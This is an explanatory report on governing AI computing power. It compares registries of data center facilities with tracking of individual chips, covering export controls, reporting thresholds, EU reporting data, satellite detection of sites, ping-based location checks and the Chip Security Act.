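# Registering data centers or tracking chips: two ways to oversee AI computing power

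## What a facility registry and a chip record each contain

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell series are the best-known examples. The largest models need many thousands of these chips, so companies house them in data centers and connect them into clusters that can work on one job.

A government that wants to know who holds AI computing power can keep a registry of facilities, a registry of chips, or both. A facility registry is an official list of sites with AI computing power above some threshold, including each site's operator, location and capacity. A chip record gives the serial number, holder and approved location of one chip or server. Together, these records make up a chip registry, which a manufacturer, a government or an international body could keep.

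### Why governments want these records

The most immediate reason to keep these records is to enforce export controls, since a country that restricts where chips may go needs a way to find out where they went. Domestic regulators who want safety tests on very large models also need to know who has enough chips to train one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have large computing providers report the locations of their data centers, and Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* sketches a scheme in which anyone with a large number of chips registers training runs in advance. International agreements on AI, if states ever sign them, would need the records too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into parts, two of which concern hardware directly. States would have to account for the use of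 the data centers they know about, and they would have to satisfy themselves that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A list of sites helps with the first task but does little to reveal hidden chips, which chip records might help find.

Since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, has limited foreign access to advanced AI chips, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. The controls mainly target China, and their terms have changed repeatedly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how BIS allowed sales to China of the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, if the chips passed through a US testing laboratory on the way from Taiwan so that the United States could apply a 25 percent tariff.

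In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which a controlled chip reaches a place or user that its sale did not allow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought China the computing power of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The November rule also requires a licence for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) explained that remote computing through third countries could otherwise defeat the limits on shipping. BIS therefore has to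 find out both where a chip is and who is using it remotely, because a chip can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

### From chip to data center

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a current example of how AI chips are grouped into trays and racks. Its AI chip is the B300. Each compute tray, a flat server less than five centimetres high, holds four B300s and two ordinary processors, and has its own storage and network ports. A rack holds eighteen trays, or 72 AI chips, and a fast internal network lets all 72 work as a single machine. Lenovo, which sells the rack, rates it at 135 kilowatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, with peaks of up to 155 kilowatts for the rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 1.4 kilowatts for the chip alone and 2.12 after adding its share of the host processor, networking and cooling. Analysts often estimate how many chips a building holds from its power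 supply, so their estimates depend on which figure they use. The preceding GB200 rack also had 72 chips but drew about 120 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's *Hardware* guide. The GB300's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, again has 72 chips per rack in Nvidia's datasheet and is already in full production.

Data centers connect racks into clusters. The server maker GIGABYTE sells a set of 16 GB300 racks with 1,152 chips in total. For the GB200 generation, Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes eight-rack blocks that need 1.2 megawatts per block, and clusters of 128 racks with 9,216 chips or more.

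The data center is the building or campus that houses this equipment, with its power supply and cooling, and it may hold several clusters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of large AI sites, lists a campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The campus has 824 megawatts of IT power, which is the power available to servers, networks and storage but not cooling. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in total, and individual sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000.

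To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts their computing power to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same power. It bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second. A B300 can perform about 5,000 trillion, so 100,800 of them can perform 5.04 × 10²⁰. Epoch AI converts this to 254,674 H100-equivalents, or about two and a half per B300. The whole Abilene campus has 1,018,696 H100-equivalents, which is roughly 400,000 chips in 5,600 racks if all the chips are of the Blackwell generation.

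The H100-equivalent is a crude unit because the conversion leaves out memory and the speed gained from 4-bit arithmetic. According to SemiAnalysis' figures, a B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. Two sites with equal H100-equivalents may therefore be suited to quite different work.

### The life of a chip

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies fabricate, package and test them. The first record, a serial number, dates from this stage. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing power, notes that most makers of AI chips already issue serial numbers. A server maker then mounts the chips in trays and the trays in racks. Lenovo builds its racks to order and tests them again before shipping, so it is well placed to match each chip's serial number to a tray, rack and customer.

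The sale may go through a distributor or reseller, and each seller keeps its own invoices. BIS gets a record only where its rules require one, such as a licence application or the report exporters must file for sales under the new exception for US-headquartered buyers.

Once the servers arrive, the owner installs them in its own building or in one that a separate operator runs. A third company, the tenant, may rent the space or the computing time. After installation, the operator usually knows the most about the hardware. Chip operators track each chip's power consumption and temperature, according to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips. Some of the hardware is kept as spares rather than put into service. Lenovo recommends that customers who want next-day repairs keep spare trays on site equal to 2% of their order. For an order of 100,800 chips, that would be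 about 500 trays holding 2,000 chips.

Nvidia has also begun to gather information on chips after sale. On December 1, 2026, IANS reported that the company would require "neocloud" providers (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software confirms which Nvidia products a provider has and where they are, so that BIS can audit them. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that no company alone could stop smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

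Records of a chip are thinnest toward the end of its life. An owner may sell used servers to a buyer who then resells them, and where no licence rule applies, the only records may be those kept by the two parties to each sale. Scrapping a chip can leave even fewer records. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning for any chip that its owner declares inoperable or obsolete, much as states handle chemical or nuclear materials, so that these chips do not return to the market unnoticed.

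A chip registry would combine these records into one history for each chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested adding a physical identifier to each chip during production and requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed tracking state-of-the-art chips from fabrication to data center to destruction. Much of this information already exists, but it is spread across several companies, none of which can follow a chip through its whole life.

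### One site and one of its chips

The table shows what an official might see for a site and for a single chip inside it. The site column follows the Abilene entry in Epoch AI's database, which is private research, and adds a few fields that an official registry would need. The chip column, including the serial number, is invented.

| Field | Entry for the site | Record for one chip |
|---|---|---|
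| Identity | OpenAI Stargate Abilene | B300, serial number EX-0417-22931 |
| Place in the hardware | Campus of several buildings | Building 3, rack 212, tray 7 |
| Location | Street address in Abilene, Texas | Approved location: the same address |
| Operator | The company running the buildings (Epoch AI has no such field) | No field |
| Owner | Oracle | Holder: Oracle |
| User | OpenAI | No field, or a declared purpose |
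| Quantity | Number of each chip type by date, such as 100,800 B300s on May 23, 2026 | One |
| Capacity | 824 megawatts of IT power; 1,018,696 H100-equivalents | About 2.5 H100-equivalents |
| History | Construction progress, power and capacity at each date | Made in January; to the server maker in February; to Oracle in April |
| Last check | Date of the latest inspection | Date of the latest location check |
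| End of entry | Site closes or drops below the threshold | Certificate of destruction |

An official can learn from the site entry how much computing power the site has, how fast it is growing and which companies to call about it. Someone worried about a very large training run needs this information. The entry doesn't show where the chips came from or whether they are the same ones that were there last month. If the owner sold 5,000 B300s and bought 5,000 other B300s, every figure in the entry would stay the same.

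If customs officers find a B300 in a crate, they can use its serial number to look up who should have it, where it should be and who has had it before. They can't use the site entry for this because it doesn't list serial numbers. But a single chip record doesn't show whether the chip is part of a cluster of 100,000 or the only one in a laboratory. An official would have to count every record with the same approved location to see how many chips were there, and would still not know whether they were connected into one machine.

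The site figures are also less certain than they appear. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 90% of its sites and a user for 74%, and grades each name as confident, likely or speculative. Where companies have not disclosed the number of chips, it usually estimates the number by dividing the site's IT power by the IT power per chip. An official registry could require operators to report the actual number, which would be better evidence than an estimate but would be unverified until someone checked it.

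### Who holds a chip, where it is and what it computes

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the chip registry, location verification and the monitoring of use as separate mechanisms, though discussions of chip tracking often conflate them. A chip registry holds claims about who has a chip and where it is supposed to be. Location verification confirms that the chip is there, for example by sending an inspector or measuring how quickly the chip replies to a server at a known place. Monitoring of use covers the computations the chip runs.

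Location verification depends on some kind of registry. An official who learns that a chip is in Malaysia can't tell whether it belongs there without a record of where it is supposed to be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026) therefore calls for a single entity to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

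Neither a registry nor a location check shows what a chip is doing. The CAIS Action Fund says the location software it supports would confirm a chip's approximate region without revealing the models or data on it. Monitoring use takes different equipment, such as the in-chip security features, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and power sensors that Baker and colleagues consider. They caution that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Such monitoring is far more intrusive than recording a serial number, so someone could object to it without objecting to a record of who owns the hardware.

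The registry proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would store each chip's declared purpose alongside its owner, transfers and location. The declared purpose is only what the holder has told the registry. By contrast, Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats end location, end user and end use as separate things to verify. This separation matters under the November rule because a chip can be at its approved address while serving a customer who would need a licence.

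### Four changes that can make a record wrong

Both records describe a moment, and the hardware and the companies around it keep changing. Four kinds of change are useful for testing how well each record holds up:

- Movement. A chip leaves its approved location for another building or another country.
- Storage. Chips sit in a warehouse, or on a shelf as spares, and draw no power. A registry of operating sites may have no place for them, and Avellar notes that timing-based location checks offer limited visibility before chips are deployed.
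- Reassembly. Servers that used to stand in different places, or in a cluster that its owner has since broken up, become part of a new cluster somewhere else.
- Change of owner or user. No hardware moves at all. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. If another company took over the computing time tomorrow, every serial number and every address would still be correct.

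## The case for registering facilities

A facility registry could cover a large share of the world's AI computing power by tracking a small number of buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large US sites, which together had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide at the time. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total. A modest government office could keep track of 86 sites, while tracking the millions of chips inside them would be a much bigger job.

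Large sites are also hard to move. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. An owner can truck the servers to another country but must leave the rest behind, which at a 100-megawatt site is worth about $1.2 billion. Construction takes months or years and begins with clearing land, so officials can learn of a site long before the first chip arrives.

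A facility registry can also cover hardware that a chip registry would struggle to include. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium, and install them in their own data centers, often without an outside sale or export licence that would leave a record. Many older chips reached their owners before any chip registry existed. An operator that has to declare all the hardware in its building must count all of these chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that remote location checks would need new chips or an added processor, whereas inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips straight away.

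Registering a facility also identifies an operator whom officials can question. If the declared capacity looks wrong, they can demand the operator's records and fine it for a false answer. This is harder with a chip, because the last recorded holder may have sold it long ago.

### From threshold to penalty

Several laws and proposals already contain parts of a facility registry. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. BIS set out this requirement in detail in the Federal Register (2024). The EU has required data centers to report their energy use since 2024. In the U.S. Senate, Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), and Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial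 Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would also halt the building of AI data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards.

Any registry needs a threshold, and the highest of these four is almost a hundred times the lowest. The last column of the table converts each to a number of B300s. The conversions from megawatts use 1.9 kilowatts per chip, as in Lenovo's rack, plus Epoch AI's allowance for other IT equipment. Where the threshold counts the whole site's power, they also include Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and electrical losses.

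| Scheme | Threshold | Approximate number of B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register proposal, 2024 | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, on machines linked at over 300 gigabits per second | 20,000 |
| U.S. Senate disclosure bill, 2026 | Power demand of 25 megawatts or more | 9,000 |
| U.S. Senate moratorium bill, 2026 | More than 20 megawatts, with liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts | 7,000 |
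| European Commission regulation, 2024 | IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts | 230 |

The unit used for a threshold matters as much as the number. A threshold in operations per second covers smaller clusters as chips improve. Reaching 10²⁰ took about 50,000 H100s, but it takes only 20,000 B300s. BIS also left open which kind of arithmetic to count. If 4-bit operations counted, fewer than 7,000 B300s would reach the threshold, because the chip is three times as fast in that format. A threshold in megawatts lets more computing go unregistered over time, because each new generation of chips does more computing with the same power. To account for improving chips, the executive order required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions over time.

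A regulator must also decide what counts as one site. The Sanders bill counts all buildings on connected land as one site if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. It also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power supply. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and stand within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network joins them. The BIS proposal was based only on the network, not on buildings. A campus with two separate clusters could therefore be one entry under the Sanders bill but none under the BIS proposal.

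The operator then makes a first declaration. The Warner bill would require this at least 180 days before a new site opens, with estimates for the first year, and would give existing sites 180 days from the law's enactment. BIS wanted companies to report clusters they planned to acquire within six months. Early notice lets officials compare a company's plan with what it later builds.

Under the BIS proposal, companies would have notified the agency every quarter, after which BIS would have sent detailed questions and allowed 30 days for the answers. Companies would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so it could not stop reporting as soon as it sold or dismantled a cluster. Under the Warner bill, operators would report once a year, by the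 end of December, on the previous calendar year, so a change in January 2027 might not reach the government until December 2028. Annual reporting may suit a study of water use, but it would leave an AI registry badly out of date, because the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Inspections let the government check what companies declare. BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government inspect a company's records, premises and property and take sworn testimony. The Sanders bill would give the Energy Department similar powers, including subpoenas. *Mechanisms* says inspectors would count the chips on site, then install security cameras to check that declared chips do not leave. Repeat visits could be fairly brief if the cameras worked and the operator had not expanded.

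The last step is to penalize missing or false declarations. The Warner bill would fine operators up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report, and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report or filing a false report. A full year at the higher rate comes to $36.5 million. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, that is about 5% of the cost of a 25-megawatt site but only about 0.1% of the cost of a gigawatt site. The Sanders bill would let the Energy Department make future permits depend on compliance, which would probably worry a fast-growing company more than the fine.

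### What governments have tried

The US duty to report clusters barely got started. BIS sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models, and proposed a rule that September. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and clusters, and that answering its questions would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. These numbers are small for a national reporting system, which supports the claim that a registry limited to the largest holders need not be burdensome. But President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule, so nobody knows how complete the reports would have been. The rule would have covered US companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, but not foreign companies' clusters abroad.

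The Validated End User program reached some of those foreign sites by offering them a benefit. BIS had long used the program to let vetted foreign buyers receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, and in autumn 2024 it opened the program to data centers. To qualify, operators had to give BIS information about their sites, security and customers, and accept visits by US officials. In January 2025 BIS included an expanded version in its "AI diffusion" rule, which capped the computing power that many countries could import, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. A list of this kind can include detailed information about approved sites, but it omits companies that never apply, which may be the ones an export control agency most wants to know about.

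Congress returned to the subject in 2026, this time with bills about the resources that data centers use. The Warner bill, which King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* lists as S.5054, would collect monthly electricity and water use, peak demand and backup power for each covered site, and the government would publish the results. The Sanders bill would require public quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its financing, emissions, noise and jobs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would make developers disclose information before they build. It went to committee in April, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 8488* (2026). Another House bill, introduced in July and described in AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Department survey data centers'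 resource consumption.

None of these bills has become law, and neither Senate bill would require operators to report how many AI chips they hold. Either could still serve as the basis for a registry, since it would tell the government which large sites exist and how much power they use. A requirement to report the number and type of chips would be simple to draft. It would also change the politics, because residents want to know about water and noise, while chip numbers interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. BIS planned to keep the responses it received confidential, whereas both Senate bills rely on making the information public.

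The EU's database is the best evidence on how a compulsory register works in practice. It is meant to measure energy and water use, and the European Commission publishes the results as aggregates. The first reporting deadline was September 15, 2024 and the second was May 15, 2025, according to a guide from the industry association EUDCA. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a consultants' analysis of the first round for the Commission, drew on returns from 770 data centers, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. It had no usable data from six member states and returns from only one or two sites in each of another five. Germany had the highest reporting rate, at 73%, perhaps helped by a national law that sets a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. The rate was 50% in France, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden.

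The 35% is only a rough measure of compliance, because the estimated total includes sites below 500 kilowatts, most of which had no duty to report. The consultants could not find out how many of these sites there were. No member state could supply a full count of the data centers on its territory, so the estimate relies on Data Center Map, a commercial directory to which operators submit entries voluntarily. Eunews (2026), using the same directory, reported almost 2,800 sites in August 2026. Some of the increase must be new construction and some may be better counting, but the figures do not separate the two. A government that starts a registry without an independent list of sites will have the same trouble working out how many operators have ignored it.

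Many of the returns also contained errors. Only 77% of the reporting sites gave figures that passed the consultants' plausibility tests. Some sites reported using almost no power per square metre of floor, and others reported running at full load for more hours than there are in a year. The consultants suspected typing mistakes and confused units. They also thought the measure of server capacity might be too vague to capture the performance of GPU-based servers, which matter most for AI.

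Over half of the reporting sites were colocation sites, where an operator rents space to customers who bring their own servers. The EU rules tell these operators to collect equipment data from their tenants, a requirement that the Uptime Institute (2025), which sets widely used standards for data centers, says "has proved to be unworkable". The operator often has no right to the information, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it does know. *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, by the law firm DLA Piper, also names confidentiality as one of the scheme's main problems. An AI registry would soon face the same difficulty, because tenants, not operators, know how many chips are in the racks. It would probably have to require the chips' owner to report as well as the operator.

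A site entry does not automatically cover chips of every age. In the EU, according to EUDCA's guide, operators need to report on IT equipment only if they installed it after June 6, 2024. A registry could include older hardware, but legislators would have to require it.

Supporters of an AI registry can answer that the EU chose a hard version of the task. Its threshold equals about three racks of B300s, and it applied to thousands of operators in their first year. Only 55 of the 770 returns came from sites above 10 megawatts. I expect a registry limited to sites of that size would be more complete, because it would cover fewer companies and those companies could afford compliance departments. But this can't be checked against the EU's data, since nobody knows how many sites above 10 megawatts failed to report.

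### Finding sites that nobody declared

One objection is that operators with something to hide will not register. A registry can therefore cover them only if officials can find large sites without their help.

Epoch AI's researchers have shown that outsiders can locate AI data centers using public and commercial sources. They start with news reports, company announcements and other databases, then look for the site in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. When they read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, they also found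 new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Permits contain details that satellite images don't show. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and size. Applications may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Local governments differ in whether they publish these documents, and practice varies even more outside the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company statements alone and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

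Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power from the number and size of its cooling units. Where it had another figure to compare, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, although it had used some of the same data to tune the model. It expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. The model first gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The estimates are accurate enough to show that a large undeclared site exists, but too rough to catch an operator that understates its capacity by a fifth.

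Governments could improve on this with power data. Epoch AI has used a grid operator's announcements of large new customers, but a government can demand records that researchers cannot buy. Under the Warner bill, officials could ask electricity and water utilities for the same information that operators must report, and a confidentiality agreement with an operator would not excuse a utility from answering. A utility will usually notice a new customer that draws 25 megawatts. Some AI sites start on their own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, so they would appear late in the utility's records. In the United States, however, those turbines also need an air permit.

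As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI computing power in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the world total is uncertain. Epoch AI bases that total on estimates of chip sales, so even measuring how much the database misses depends on counting chips.

Much of the other 54% is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI has not yet added to its list, rather than in hidden ones. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. The 46% also does not show how well satellite images would work against a government determined to conceal a site, because most of the companies on the list announced their projects or filed for permits. I think the figures support a narrower claim, which is that a company would find it very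 hard to keep a site of several hundred megawatts hidden for long in a country with public permits and commercial satellite coverage.

The evidence is weaker for other kinds of sites. Epoch AI says it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant share of computing power. Its cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power. Even when it knows a site well, the two companies involved often keep the user secret.

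Experts on verification put less weight on this kind of search than the registry's supporters do. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their main methods, which include whistleblowers and national intelligence. *Mechanisms* goes further and favors tracking chips over looking for secret data centers, arguing that covert sites may be hard to detect, while only a few companies make the chips. It also predicts that developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run across many data centers, which would make finding the biggest buildings less important. It still supports monitoring both chips and data centers.

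### Small sites and the limits of a total

Spreading a training run across sites is a serious problem for any registry with a high threshold. *Mechanisms* gives 5,000 chips as an example of a small or medium-sized holding that could be combined with others for a large run. A site with 5,000 B300s would need about 11 megawatts of IT power, or 13 to 15 megawatts in total. That is below the power threshold in both Senate bills, but ten such sites would hold the equivalent of more than 125,000 H100s.

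A lower threshold would help, but it would add more entries to the register. A threshold of 10 megawatts of IT power would cover the 5,000-chip site and would have produced only 55 entries from the EU's first round, which seems manageable. The EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts would bring in hospitals, banks and web hosts that have few or no AI chips. A regulator could exclude most of these by counting AI chips instead of megawatts, but it would then have to rely on operators to report when they crossed the threshold, because a few hundred chips are hard for an outsider to detect.

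Supporters also concede that declarations become outdated. Even under the quarterly schedule that BIS proposed, a cluster could grow, shrink or change hands between two filings, and officials might not have the details until a month after the second. Inspections have the same weakness unless cameras or other equipment monitor the site between visits.

The other concession is that counting chips does not identify them. An inspector can confirm that a site holds the 20,000 B300s its operator declared, but the count would be the same if 3,000 of them had arrived through an illegal resale.

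## The case for tracking individual chips

Supporters of chip tracking want records of individual chips because counting chips can't reveal an illegal resale. Export controls restrict which chips may go to which buyers, and chip records describe this more directly than a list of data centers does.

Officials often lose track of a chip once it has left the country. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued that they had no reliable way to learn where controlled chips ended up. Dorsey (2026) made much the same complaint in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

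Few people still dispute that smuggling happens. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. Even 10,000 is only a tenth of the chips at a 100,000-chip site, so a register of sites could easily miss them.

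Supporters also think registering chips is easier than it sounds. Only a few companies design the most powerful AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. Each chip has a serial number before it leaves the supply chain, and Nvidia's recent models also contain a cryptographic key for verifying the chip's identity. A chip registry can therefore start with a complete list from the manufacturer instead of waiting for operators to come forward or searching for those that don't, as a facility registry must.

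### How a chip registry would follow a sale

The chip registries proposed since 2024 depend on each holder reporting when it passes a chip on. In one possible version, the maker of a rack of 72 B300s reports the chips' serial numbers and the buyer's name. The buyer confirms delivery and becomes the registered holder, and its address becomes the approved location. If the buyer later sells the rack, it and the new buyer both report the sale, and the registry checks whether the new buyer is allowed to have the chips. The seller stays responsible for the chips until the new buyer confirms that it has them.

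With two reports, officials don't have to rely on one company's word. If a reseller reports a sale and the buyer never confirms it, officials know within weeks which company to call. The paperwork need not be overwhelming, because companies mostly buy and sell these chips in whole servers and racks. The report on a sale of 7,200 B300s would list 100 racks, with the serial numbers in an attached file.

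Transfer reports can still be false if both parties to a sale lie. Grunewald says smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imported the chips legally, and that the shell companies then disappear. The registry would show a confirmed buyer and an approved address for chips that were no longer there. Supporters therefore want a way to check the location of the chip itself.

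### How a ping limits a chip's location

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning, pings and geofencing (software that changes how a chip behaves outside a set area) as the main technical approaches. Satellite positioning is a poor fit for data centers because the signals are too weak to get through the walls, and they are also easy to fake. Most supporters of location checks prefer pings, which work roughly as follows:

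1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a message that the chip could not have predicted.
2. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms which chip replied.
4. The server measures how long the round trip took and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and an official compares the results with the approved location in the registry.

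The calculation relies on the fact that a signal can travel only so fast:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip to the chip and back. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal could have covered at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

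The chip is usually much closer than that. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to respond. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, never closer. An official could set a limit that holds for any kind of connection by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which would extend the limit in this example to 1,500 kilometres.

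Suppose the approved location is in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. That circle includes Kuala Lumpur but also Jakarta, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. It does show that the chip is not in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. For an export control agency this may be enough. A 20-millisecond reply would be much less useful. The chip might still be in Malaysia on a slow connection, but the circle would just reach Hainan, so the ping could not rule out China.

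More landmarks narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside every circle at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a version in which the chip exchanges signals with a dozen or more servers in different places. The foundation, a think tank that supports tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and says this identifies the country almost perfectly. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. The two figures are compatible because the first is a typical result and the second is the best possible.

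Locating a chip much more precisely would be hard. Each tenth of a millisecond in the round trip adds 10 kilometres to the limit on the chip's distance, and ordinary network traffic can easily cause delays of that size. Two data centers a kilometre apart would differ by only a hundredth of a millisecond. A ping can therefore place a chip in a region, and usually in a country, but can't reliably show which building it is in. Even the country can be hard to determine near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark in the city would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China for a chip there.

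A ping doesn't show who owns the chip or who is using it. The chip can reply only if it is switched on and connected, so an unanswered ping doesn't prove smuggling.

The cost looks low. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Existing cloud servers might work instead. CSET found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a few inspections. This seems right, since an inspector, unlike a ping, can confirm which building a chip is in.

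The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A registry could then show the chip at its approved location when it was somewhere else. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

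### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version the same month. The House version had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

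In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the department names.

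Although people often call it a chip-tracking bill, it would not necessarily require pings. It allows several kinds of mechanism:

- On-site audits or inventories, carried out periodically at the approved destination.
- Periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. For US companies, Commerce must be satisfied that the company keeps secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.
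- Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server.
- Any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept statements from a large US cloud company in Germany but require pings and audits from a new reseller in Malaysia. This flexibility is useful because the risk of diversion differs so much between buyers, but it also means the Act's effect would depend heavily on the rules Commerce wrote, which could require little more than annual paperwork.

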